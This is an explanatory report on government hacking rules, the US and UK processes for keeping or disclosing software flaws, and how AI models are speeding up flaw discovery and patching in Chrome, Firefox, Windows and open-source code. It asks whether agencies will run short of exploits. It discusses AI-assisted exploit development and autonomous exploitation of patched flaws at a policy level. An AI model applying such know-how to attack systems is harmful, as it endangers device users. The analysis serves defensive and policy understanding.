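American police generally need a warrant to hack a suspect's device. Federal agents must follow Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, under which a magistrate judge can usually authorise a search only within her own district. This is a problem when a suspect hides a computer's location. In 2015 the FBI took over Playpen, a hidden website for sharing images of child abuse, and used a single warrant from a magistrate in Virginia to hack the computers of visitors far outside the state. Several courts later held that the magistrate had no authority to issue the warrant, although most let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had relied on it in good faith.

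An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2016 largely removed this problem. It allows a judge to authorise a remote search of a device outside the judge's district in two situations, as long as activities related to the crime may have occurred within the district. The first is when someone has used technology to conceal the device's location. The second is when agents are investigating damage to computers in five or more districts, such as when a criminal infects thousands of machines with the same malware. Agents must make reasonable efforts to give a copy of the warrant to the person whose device they searched or whose data they copied.

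The amendment determines which judge can sign the warrant. It does not specify how agents should break in or what they should do afterwards about the flaw they used. Rule 41 also does not govern intelligence agencies' hacking abroad, which they do under separate legal authorities.

### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

The U.S. government decides whether to disclose or withhold a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which it created in 2010. *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter Zero Day, describes the steps. An agency that discovers a zero-day sends a description to a secretariat and recommends disclosing or withholding it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they cannot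 agree, a review board votes.

The agency has seven business days to disclose a flaw once the board decides that it should. The board reviews any flaw it keeps secret every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign governments are exploiting it. Its members include the NSA and the CIA, which want flaws to exploit, but also departments with a strong interest in defence, such as Homeland Security. When the White House published parts of a revised charter in 2017, it stressed that the State and Commerce Departments also took part.

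Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that in the early years of the process only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it held, under its own version of the policy. The public did not learn of the process until 2014, when officials denied that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic. The 2017 charter made disclosure the default, unless there was an overriding intelligence, law enforcement or national security interest in using the flaw. A president can change this policy. The only part written into law is the duty to report to Congress.

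The board's reviews also have a large gap, because an agency does not have to submit a flaw that it bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a similar understanding. It only has to report that it has excluded the flaw. Sellers want such agreements when they plan to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the exemption covers some of the flaws most likely to be known to several parties. The FBI avoided a review of its San Bernardino tool in a related way, saying in 2016 that it had bought the method without the rights to the technical details.

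The first official numbers came in a one-page document, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in fiscal 2023, of which 29 were new to the process and 10 had come before the board in earlier years. The document does not give the number the government kept. It also omits how many of the 39 the products' makers later patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

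Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws that go through the review. If that was true of the new flaws in fiscal 2023, the 29 disclosures mean the agencies kept no more than three, which would be remarkably few for a government with the NSA and the CIA. The government may keep very few, but it is at least as likely that many of the flaws it uses never reach the board, or that the 90 percent figure did not hold that year.

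Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that the board can judge the risks well even when it tries. She told Zetter that Microsoft itself struggled to trace where its code was used, because other companies build it into medical devices and banking machines. Mistakes can be expensive. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), a law review article, points to WannaCry and NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017 using an exploit stolen from the NSA. If the NSA had reported the underlying flaw to Microsoft years earlier, more computers would probably have been patched.

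This complicates the idea that hacking is the safe alternative to backdoors. Monteiro argues that concern for security cannot by itself justify the positions opponents of backdoors have taken on government hacking.

### Britain's rules

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 has rules written for government hacking, which it calls "equipment interference". A minister issues the warrant for an intelligence agency, and usually a chief officer does so for the police. Except in urgent cases, a judicial commissioner, who has held high judicial office, must approve the warrant before it is used. American magistrates apply the same rule to hacking as to physical searches, and a 2016 amendment lets them authorize the hacking of a computer in another state.

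Britain and the United States are much closer in how they decide what to do with flaws. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, runs a review similar to the American one, and neither country's law requires it, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), an article from a charity that supports the NSA's museum. Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, said that Britain also released more than 90 percent of the vulnerabilities it discovered, but had to keep "some tools" for intelligence work. As with the American figure, the percentage does not show how many flaws the government keeps or how useful they are.

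### How long exploits lasted before AI

Whether a stock of exploits is worth keeping depends on how long each one stays secret. The RAND study is the best public evidence on this from the years before AI. Ablon and Bogart obtained records from a private group of vulnerability researchers, which they code-named BUSBY. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, after some 20 to 30 others were removed as too sensitive. More than half of the 207 were still publicly unknown in March 2016, when the data ended.

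Some exploits were still secret at that date, so their full lifespans were unknown. To account for this, the researchers used the statistical methods that demographers use to estimate life expectancy, counting an exploit that had stayed secret for five years as having lasted at least five. They estimated that exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years, or 2,521 days, after discovery. That is about eight times the 312 days that Bellovin and colleagues had cited in 2014. The 312-day figure came from research on zero-days that attackers were already using against victims, and such use gives defenders a chance to notice them.

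The exploits' lifespans varied widely. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, so Zero Day's summary that the flaws "generally lasted seven or more years" is too strong. The study's own summary gives 5.39 to 8.84 years as the likely life of any given exploit, which cannot be right if a quarter lasted less than 18 months. The range makes more sense as the uncertainty around the average. Ablon and Bogart found no statistically significant predictors of a long life among the features they examined, such as the type of flaw or the platform it affected.

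They also measured how often outsiders found and disclosed a flaw that BUSBY already had. The median over one-year periods was 5.76 percent, which the study usually gives as 5.7. The rate depends heavily on the length of the period, and was 0.87 percent over 90 days and 40 percent over the full 14 years. Herr and Ablon repeated this caveat in a 2017 conference presentation, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*. An agency that discards exploits for disclosed flaws every few months will find few of them each time, but its stockpile may become largely useless if it never checks.

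The yearly rate probably understates how many of the same flaws rival governments know about. RAND had no data from foreign intelligence services, so it compared BUSBY's flaws with publicly known ones, which would miss any that a foreign service had found and kept secret. The researchers acknowledged that using public knowledge as a stand-in for an adversary's was a weak assumption, and treated the result as a minimum. In another study that year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a much higher rate, with 15 to 20 percent of vulnerabilities found independently at least twice within a year. They mainly used flaws that researchers had reported in browsers and Android, where many people are looking for the same flaws.

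Even so, RAND's numbers strengthened the case for keeping flaws secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if flaws are rediscovered rarely enough and last long enough, a review board acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose anything from the NSA's stockpile. That is hard to reconcile with the government's claim that it discloses more than 90 percent, unless most of the flaws that reach the board are of little use for hacking.

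A low rate of rediscovery may mean that flaws are so common that two researchers rarely find the same one, or that they are so hard to find that few people find any. Reporting a flaw does little for the public if flaws are common, because an attacker can soon find another, but each fix sets attackers back more if flaws are rare. RAND could not tell which explanation was true, and said that both might be.

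No one appears to have repeated the RAND measurement on a private stockpile since. Google publishes a yearly count of zero-days that researchers caught attackers using (75 in 2024), but it doesn't show how long attackers had held them or how many went undetected. Even before AI, exploits usually took little time to build. Once BUSBY's researchers had a suitable flaw, they took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, although one took 955.

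The RAND figures describe a period when people searched for flaws by hand or with fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of odd input to see whether it fails. Ablon and Bogart thought private exploit developers and public bug hunters found few of the same flaws partly because they used different techniques and looked for different flaws. If both groups now run similar AI models over the same code, they are more likely to find the same flaws, and an exploit's average life could be much shorter than 6.9 years.

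## How fast is AI removing flaws from the software that matters?

Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025. In April 2026 they fixed 423, most of which Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Google and Microsoft also set records for security fixes over the next three months. Green was therefore right that AI has greatly sped up the removal of flaws from closely maintained software. Open-source projects, many of them run by volunteers, are patching far more slowly. But his forecast depends on how many flaws useful for hacking are left, which no one has measured.

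### How AI finds and fixes a flaw

Mozilla had previously tried using AI models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for flaws. The models read risky code and listed suspected ones, but too many of the reports were false. A developer may need hours to rule out a false report that took almost no effort to generate.

The results improved when engineers put better models into a harness, a program that lets a model run software as well as read code. The model can then test a suspected bug before a person reviews it. Mozilla runs many of these searches at once, each on a separate temporary machine and aimed at one source file. In its basic instruction, Mozilla tells the model that this part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test that triggers it.

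One of the Firefox bugs involved tables on web pages. The browser stored a row count in a 16-bit field, which cannot hold a number above 65,535. Firefox limited the count, but a special setting, "rowspan=0", bypassed the limit. A small test page added more than 65,535 rows to a table. Fuzzing had missed the bug for years, probably because it rarely combined that setting with such a long table. Other bugs in the same batch were 15 and 20 years old.

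Once there is a working test for a bug, someone still has to check whether the bug is already known, how serious it is and who should fix it. At Google this used to take a person 5 to 30 minutes per report, and sometimes longer. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes how the Chrome team automated most of this work. The system discards spam and duplicates, reruns the test on the affected versions, estimates the severity and sends the bug to the right developer.

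Google also uses AI to draft the patch. One agent writes several possible fixes, and a second criticises them and picks the best. The two go back and forth like a programmer and a reviewer, while other agents write tests to check that the fix works on every system Chrome supports. A developer then reviews the result. Mozilla's process still needed a lot of human work, and more than 100 people contributed code.

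### Where the delays are

Google's estimate of one to two days for triage, fixing, testing and release combined can only describe its fastest cases. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the release notes for Chrome 156 on 20 October, lists six critical flaws that people had reported 5 to 17 days earlier. The six critical flaws in the notes for Chrome 158, on 17 November, had been reported 22 to 63 days earlier. Less serious flaws can wait much longer. In September, Google fixed several medium-severity flaws that its own staff had logged in March.

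A Chrome fix also puts users at risk until they get the update, because the source code is public and an attacker can read the fix, work out the flaw and exploit it. Google says fixes typically take weeks to get from the main code to the version most people use, although it releases serious ones sooner. It is moving from a major release every four weeks to one every two, and is testing two security updates a week.

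The user then has to restart the browser, which many people put off. Chrome now restarts itself on a Mac if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Google is also working on replacing parts of the browser while it runs.

Other organisations that distribute the same code take additional time to release fixes. In mid-November Debian, which produces a version of Linux, listed 303 unresolved security issues in its packaged copy of Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on. They included flaws that Google had already fixed in Chrome 157.

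### Record counts at Google and Microsoft

Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined, which would span nearly two years at the old pace of one version every four weeks. Outsiders also reported more bugs, and by March 2026 the Chrome team had received more reports than in all of 2025. SecurityWeek's *Chrome 149 Patches 429 Vulnerabilities* links the surge to AI and notes that Google lowered its payments for bug reports in April.

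The announcements of later versions give these counts:

| Chrome version | Date in 2026 | Security fixes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | June | 429 | SecurityWeek |
| 151 | July | 370 | Google |
| 152 | 25 August | 327 | Google |
| 153 | September | 230 | Google |
| 156 | 20 October | 353 | Google |
| 158 | 17 November | 204 | Google |

Chrome 158 contained fewer fixes than Chrome 149 (204 compared with 429), but Google was also releasing versions twice as often, so the drop may not mean that Chrome is running out of flaws. If Chrome 149 contained four weeks of fixes and Chrome 158 contained two, both averaged slightly more than 100 a week. This comparison is rough because Google also fixes other flaws between major versions. For example, two updates to Chrome 155 in October contained 37 and 10 fixes.

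Microsoft releases most of its patches once a month. Its 14 July update fixed at least 570 flaws according to Krebs on Security (2026), or 622 according to The Record's *Microsoft smashes Patch Tuesday record for second successive month*. On either count, it was about three times the size of June's update, the previous record. Microsoft credited discoveries made with the help of AI.

The Next Web's *Microsoft's record Patch Tuesday, and it says AI found the bugs* gives 622 flaws as Microsoft's own figure, plus 428 in Microsoft's Edge browser. Those 428 came from Chromium, whose code Edge shares with Chrome, so adding Google's and Microsoft's totals would count many flaws twice.

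Microsoft was finding flaws faster than it could fix them. ProPublica saw a recording of a meeting in which a manager told engineers that Mythos had lived up to the hype and that they were in "a mad dash" to catch up. The leaked documents recorded more than 200 flaws rated at least "important" in the first month of testing, slightly under half of them critical, according to CPO Magazine's *Leak of Microsoft Meeting Documents Indicates Company Is Struggling to Keep Up*.

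Attackers were also still finding usable flaws. They were already exploiting two of the flaws fixed in Microsoft's July update. SecurityWeek's *Chrome 153 Patches Seventh Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) reported that in September Google fixed a Chrome flaw that attackers were exploiting, the seventh such zero-day of the year. Google had rated it only medium severity, so counts of critical flaws can miss some that attackers use.

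### The backlog in open-source software

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let organisations use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software before similar models became widely available. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical.

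Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself and publishes a running count (Anthropic, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) posted the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The May candidate count comes from Anthropic's progress report.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
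| Reported to the projects | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent. But Anthropic was reporting flaws more than six times as fast as the projects were fixing them, so the number waiting for a patch tripled.

The 90 days that Anthropic normally allows before publishing a flaw explain little of the November figure, though Anthropic pointed out in May that many of its reports were still within that period. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of the reports made by then would still have had no known patch more than five months later. However, Anthropic does miss some patches that projects release without announcing them.

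The delay starts before anyone tells a project's maintainers, the people who look after open-source software, about the flaw. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce findings and write reports, and by November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate flaws. They judged 6,009 to be real, but only 1,862 of these had gone to the projects. Anthropic sent the projects another 3,225 findings without the outside check. Several maintainers said they were short of time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

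Anthropic said in May that serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch. That average presumably leaves out bugs that no one had patched yet, which would make it too low. Companies fixing their own code with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model available to the public, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies did not have to report the flaws to someone else and wait for a volunteer to fix them.

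Many of the findings are also less serious than the AI rated them. By May, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical and found that 90.6 percent were real but only 62.4 percent deserved that rating. Garrity (2026) found a wider gap between Claude's ratings and the maintainers' in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Claude rated 91.5 percent of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

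Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's records were inconsistent. The dashboard counted 421 patched flaws at the time, while the detailed list marked only 202 as fixed. The list also contained 245 withdrawn findings, which made him doubt Anthropic's claim that more than 90 percent of the findings were real. A withdrawn finding was not necessarily false, but some of the reports waiting for a patch may never need one.

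Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* objected that outsiders could not check the data and rejected the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. In a June review of the public evidence, the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Green's argument does not depend on Mythos being better than other models, as long as defenders have some model that works. Google's October release notes credit OpenAI's security tool with finding a critical flaw in Chrome.

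The open-source backlog also affects closely maintained products, because they contain a lot of open-source code. For example, the FBI's supplier got into the San Bernardino iPhone through Mozilla code. Chrome depends on more than 2,300 pieces of outside software, and Google ships about 1,700 of them to users in some form. A large company can patch its own copy of a library without waiting for the volunteers who maintain it, but it first has to know about the flaw.

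### Found, fixed and remaining

More flaws have been found than fixed, sometimes far more. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, according to Anthropic's technical account. The flaws remaining in a program include unfixed flaws that are already known as well as those no one has found.

A software maker can fix a record number of flaws and still leave many. After 400 fixes, a program that started with 500 flaws has 100 left, and one that started with 10,000 has 9,600 left, but the maker's announcement would look the same in both cases. The announcement may also come early in a long search or near the end.

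A better measure is how many new flaws a fixed amount of searching finds. If a company spends the same amount on the same model each month and finds 100 flaws, then 40, then 10, it is probably running out of flaws that this model can find. Companies would have to publish how much they searched as well as what they found to show this for real software. Neither Google's release notes nor Mozilla's monthly counts include the amount of searching.

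Even a clear fall in the number of flaws found might not last. Anthropic says that Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla had improved its harness in the meantime, so the model does not account for the whole increase. But if the older system had stopped finding flaws, someone could have wrongly concluded that Firefox had few left.

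The other useful measure is how often separate searches find the same flaw, because that overlap can be used to estimate the total number of flaws. If one team finds *A* flaws, another finds *B*, and *C* flaws are in both sets, the total is roughly *A* × *B* ÷ *C*. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 80, and 20 are on both lists. The estimated total is 100 × 80 ÷ 20, or 400. The teams have found 160 different flaws between them, so about 240 are left. If 60 were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 133. The teams would have found 120 of those, leaving about 13.

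This calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two teams using similar AI models may both find the easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones. Their findings would then overlap more than those of independent searches, and the calculation would underestimate how many flaws remain. An intelligence agency with a different model or better researchers might still find many of them.

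Separate searches are already finding the same flaws, but there is too little public evidence to estimate how often. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's list that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. In June VulnCheck described a flaw in OpenSSL, which is widely used encryption software, that a company called AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's long queue of unreported flaws makes such overlap more likely, because others have months to find them too.

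Chrome's release notes give some reason to doubt that critical flaws will soon run out. Google's September update and the releases of Chrome 156 and 158 fixed a total of 23. Google credits its own staff with finding only 5 of them. Outsiders found the other 18, including 10 reported by one researcher, Xinyang Ge, whom several entries list as working at Anthropic. Google had not fixed these 18 despite months of scanning its own code with AI. A graphics component called ANGLE had critical flaws in June, August, September, October and November.

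The results were different for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received five findings from a Mythos search. Three were false alarms, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability, according to Garrity's summary. Either curl had few flaws left or Mythos was poor at finding them. Curl is also far smaller than a browser, so Green's forecast might come true for programs like it years before it does for Chrome. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs but was pleased with its progress.

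### Flaws in new code

Finding every old flaw would not be enough if developers kept adding new ones. Google says scanning Chrome's whole codebase cannot keep up with its developers' changes, so it also uses AI to check changes as they come in. In May these checks stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users, including one critical flaw.

That figure excludes the flaws the checks missed, which are the ones that matter for Green's forecast. Google's triage system records when each flaw entered the code, but the release notes don't include those dates. If Google published them, outsiders could see whether the hundreds of fixes mostly removed old flaws or recently introduced ones.

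A change in one part of a program can make old code elsewhere dangerous, for example by sending it data that another part used to check first. Google's AI looks for such interactions between new and old code before it accepts a change. In May, Mozilla was still planning to check each change to Firefox as it arrived.

Developers also use AI to write code, which can add flaws faster. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks and found security flaws in 45 percent of the results. Veracode chose tasks that were easy to get wrong, so this is not the rate for ordinary software, and the models of 2026 are much stronger. The test also measured what a model wrote on its own, whereas a company can have a second model check the code before release. Even with that check, a company that writes ten times as much code could still release more flaws.

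### Defences that work without finding the flaw

All 23 of those critical Chrome flaws were errors in how the program used its memory. Some were buffer overflows or similar errors, and many of the others were "use after free" errors, in which the program gives up a piece of memory and then keeps using it. An attacker can put their own data there in the meantime to take control.

These errors are common because most of Chrome is written in C++, an older programming language that leaves programmers to manage much of the memory themselves. Rust, a newer language, prevents most of them by rejecting unsafe code before it can run. Google is using Rust for new components and to replace parts that have had many flaws, such as those that read images and fonts. Rewriting all of Chrome would be an enormous job, but Google expects AI to speed up projects that would once have taken years.

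In the meantime, Google is making the C++ code safer. Developers have changed much of it to store a memory block's length with its address, so the program can check that it stays inside the block. Google says 97 percent of Chrome's own code now passes its strict checks for unsafe use of memory blocks. Another measure aims to stop up to 90 percent of use-after-free flaws in the main part of the graphics process, though it reduces speed somewhat. Google expects the gains from such additions to shrink within a few years, which is one reason it wants to move to Rust.

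Apple has built a similar defence, Memory Integrity Enforcement, into its chips, starting with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. It gives each block of memory a hidden tag, and a program can use the block only with a pointer, or stored address, that carries the same tag. If an overflow runs into the next block, or a program uses memory it has already given up, the tags should no longer match and the phone stops the program. The mistake is still in the code, but it is much harder to exploit. Older iPhones lack the necessary hardware.

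Mozilla saw the benefit of such defences when it read the logs of its AI searches. Researchers had earlier escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering "prototypes", shared templates from which other objects in the browser take their properties. Mozilla locked the templates against changes instead of fixing each case separately. The logs showed that the AI models tried this route many times and failed.

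These defences can have flaws of their own. In the same search, a model found a gap in RLBox, a system that Firefox uses to isolate outside code. The defences also do not cover every kind of mistake. Many of the less serious flaws in Chrome's September update were missing permission checks or misleading displays, mistakes a programmer can make in Rust as easily as in C++. Early in 2026, Google's AI found a flaw more than 13 years old that let a compromised web page process make the browser read files on the user's computer. The flaw, which would have been useful to a spy who wanted those files, appears to have been a mistake about what the browser should trust rather than a memory error.

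## Will governments run short of usable exploits?

Governments will probably keep getting into old and neglected devices, but they could run short of exploits for phones that Apple and Google keep up to date. Professional exploit developers disagree about how likely such a shortage is. Public data show no shortage so far. The broker Crowdfense offered as much for an iPhone exploit in spring 2026 as in 2024, and Google counted between 60 and 100 zero-days in use each year from 2021 to 2025. But most of those data predate April 2026, when AI began removing flaws on a large scale.

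### What people in the exploit trade expect

TechCrunch asked people who find, sell or study exploits about Green's forecast and published their replies on 31 August 2026. Luna Tong, who has worked for two companies known for developing exploits for governments, agreed with Green and described a temporary gold rush for flaws. On this view, AI is making exploit developers more productive for now, but defenders are using up the same supply of flaws. Another researcher, with more than ten years in the trade, also feared that AI would eventually favour defenders and make human bug hunters less useful. Begeek's *IA et cybersécurité* (2026) summarises the interviews in French.

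Begeek attributes the same view to Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense. He said that no state would give up surveillance, and that exploiting flaws was the most democratic system available. He presumably meant that hacking reaches chosen targets while a backdoor exposes everyone. Stagno has a commercial reason to say this, since Crowdfense would lose business if governments got backdoors. But Bellovin and colleagues, who had no such commercial interest, made a similar argument in 2014.

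Three people still in the trade and one who had left it disagreed. They expected AI to find the easy bugs sooner and leave the complex ones, which governments pay most for. Hamid Kashfi went further, saying that for every bug AI finds and reports, there are probably 20 that it does not. He founded the security company DarkCell and works for Xbow, which makes AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. His number is a guess, and it covers bugs in general, most of which would not help anyone break into a phone.

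There is some evidence that AI finds more than trivial bugs. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that half of the vulnerabilities AI discovers can lead to remote code execution. Remote code execution lets an attacker run a program of their choice on someone else's machine over a network, which is what spyware operators need. But a dangerous flaw can still be easy to find, and the figure covers all kinds of software, so it does not show whether AI is finding the rare flaws that make up an iPhone exploit chain.

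Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought attackers had the advantage for now, because AI finds flaws for them and people who let AI write their programs add new ones. She pointed out that finding more flaws does not make anyone patch faster. She nevertheless expected governments to demand exceptional access again.

Katie Moussouris, who now runs Luta Security, said that phones and laptops without bugs were still a long way off. She expected pressure for backdoors to grow once flaws became much harder to find, but no real turning point until after the next American presidential election, in November 2028. That is only about three months after Green's two-year period ends in August 2028, but Moussouris was giving the earliest time she thought likely, while Green was giving a time by which he expected major software to have run out of usable exploits.

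### Agencies can search with AI too

Government hackers can use the same models as software makers, including Mythos. Agencies do not publish what they find, so the public evidence comes mainly from other attackers. In testimony that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in June, Google described criminals who had used an AI model to help find a zero-day and build an exploit for it, which they planned to use on many victims. Google added that older or weaker models could also do such work inside a purpose-built harness. An intelligence agency has more money and skill than these criminals, so it can presumably do at least as well.

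In August 2025 the hacker magazine Phrack published an analysis of the contents of a computer used by a hacker who probably worked for a state. Phrack linked him to North Korea, but Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege* concludes that he was probably aligned with China. His browsing history showed that he used AI heavily to translate code between programming languages, and sometimes to review and debug it. These are ordinary programming tasks, so they are little evidence of whether agencies now find zero-days with AI.

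An agency also needs the flaws it finds to stay unfixed. Suppose its AI finds 50 useful flaws in a phone's software, and the maker's own search finds 90 percent of them within six months. Once the maker fixes those, the agency has five left, and they may not fit together into a chain. The essay *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* concludes that defenders with AI will eventually have the advantage over attackers with AI.

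To stay ahead, an agency has to find flaws that the maker misses. It might spend more on computing, use a better model or obtain the maker's source code. Apple can search its own source code, while outsiders usually have to work from the finished program, which is harder to read. Theft could reduce that advantage. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a review of the zero-days of 2025, describes a Chinese-linked campaign that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. The authors, who work at Google, warn that the thieves could use stolen code to find new flaws in the companies' products.

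Agencies and their suppliers also know how to turn a flaw into a working exploit. iVerify, a phone security company, argues that AI has made iPhone bugs easier to find but has not made exploits easier to build, because the people who know the techniques keep them private. That protects established exploit developers from newcomers. This advantage may not last, since Epoch AI's June review found that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws. Skill at building exploits also does not help once the software maker has fixed the flaws those exploits rely on.

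### Old phones and other easy targets

Devices that miss updates will stay open to attack however many flaws their makers fix. AI makes late updates more dangerous because an attacker can use a model to work out the flaw from the patch and write the exploit.

Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, gives the main figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's September study, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers had exploited 141 of those disclosed in these eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's analysts attributed the increase to fast attacks using high-risk flaws, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". One of them, Kelli Vanderlee, told Greig that attackers might find it easier to have AI study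 patches than to look for unknown flaws. In November, Google reported an AI system that exploited patched flaws without human input, according to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*.

Police with a seized phone may benefit most from security fixes. While they keep the phone off networks, it doesn't install updates, so it keeps every flaw it had when it was seized. If Apple fixes one of those flaws a year later, the police or their supplier can study the patch to learn how to exploit the flaw on the seized phone. As makers fix more flaws, they therefore reveal more ways into phones already held as evidence. Investigators would still have to get past the passcode and the phone's hardware protections, and most people will eventually replace their phones with better protected ones.

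Remote spying on a careful target differs from opening a seized phone because the target's phone keeps updating. Green limited his forecast to well-maintained devices and software, so the persistence of old phones shows how much the forecast leaves out but doesn't disprove it. A shortage of exploits would also be uneven. An agency might be able to open nearly every phone seized in 2024 but hack hardly any new phones remotely.

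Intelligence services can also attack the equipment around a phone or computer. Charrier and colleagues found that 43 of the 90 zero-days of 2025 were in products for businesses, and 21 of those were in security and networking equipment. State espionage groups favoured such equipment, which often cannot run the software that detects intruders. Exploits for it are also cheaper. According to Trend Micro, Crowdfense advertised $50,000 to $100,000 for flaws in various routers and firewalls, compared with millions for a phone. Spies can often get a company's files this way, but the method usually doesn't let a detective read a suspect's encrypted messages, because the router handles them only in encrypted form.

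### Whether new code will replenish the supply

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, one reader of Green's post guessed that companies using AI were adding insecure features faster than they were fixing old flaws.

Thomas Ptacek, a veteran security researcher, replied that this matters less for phones. Hacking a phone generally depends on flaws in its platform (the operating system and other low-level software beneath the apps), which changes less than app code. Ptacek argued that AI is producing more fixes than new features in platform code, and that safeguards are easier to add there because the code works within tight limits. Apple and Google already support that work. He accepted that agencies might turn to flaws in apps over time, but expected them to focus on a couple of apps, which the makers could also strengthen.

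Recent attacks support the first part of his reply. Charrier and colleagues examined the exploits attackers used in 2025 to escape from browser sandboxes. All of them relied on parts of the operating system or the hardware, and none on a general flaw in the browser's own sandbox. But some of these parts came from neither Apple nor Google. Two exploits attacked software for the Adreno and Mali graphics chips used in many Android phones. Even if Google checks its own Android code thoroughly, it still depends on chip companies to check theirs.

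An attacker may also be able to avoid attacking the platform itself. Charrier and colleagues report that some attackers needed fewer flaws, or even just one, because they settled for access to a single app or service. That access could be enough for an investigator who only wants a suspect's chats. Ptacek's argument is therefore stronger for spyware that takes over a whole phone than for a tool that reads one app's data. WhatsApp and Signal would be obvious targets, but their makers know that and can scan each change for flaws before release.

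Defences that don't depend on finding each flaw could matter as much as AI. Two researchers who sell flaws to zero-day companies said they worried less about AI than about the new protections in modern devices, according to Begeek. Memory errors made up roughly 35 percent of the zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted for 2025, and use-after-free errors were especially common in attacks on browsers and operating system kernels. Apple designed its memory tagging to stop attackers from exploiting these errors. If such protections work well, agencies could lose access to new phones even if the code contains many flaws that no AI has found.

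### How quickly a stockpile could shrink

If an agency acquires exploits at a steady rate, its stock eventually settles at the number it acquires each year multiplied by their average life in years, so halving that life halves the stock. The figures below are illustrative, except for 6.9 years, the average life the RAND study estimated before AI.

| Exploits acquired per year | Average life | Working exploits in stock |
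|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 years | 69 |
| 10 | 6 months | 5 |
| 5 | 6 months | 2.5 |

The agencies in the first two rows are equally good at finding or buying exploits, but the second has 93 percent fewer. To keep a stock of 69 exploits that last six months on average, it would have to acquire 138 a year. AI might make that possible for a large intelligence service. A police force that buys from outside suppliers would have to pay for every replacement.

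The drop could also be fast. Suppose the agency has 69 exploits when their average life falls to six months, and each is equally likely to stop working on any given day. If the agency keeps acquiring ten a year, it will have about 14 after one year and 6 after two. Makers could cause this kind of sudden loss, which Green predicted, by finding the flaws the agency uses sooner than they used to, even if they don't find every flaw.

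Chains make a shortage worse because an agency missing one link can't get into the phone, even if it has good exploits for the others. If a chain needs four links, and the agency has a working exploit for each link 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it has a full chain 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). If each link is available only half the time, that falls to 6 percent.

Spare exploits would make a full chain available much more often. If the agency has three possible exploits for each link, and each works half the time, at least one works 87.5 percent of the time. The full chain is then available about 59 percent of the time instead of 6 percent. An agency with a small budget is less likely to have spares, so it would run short first.

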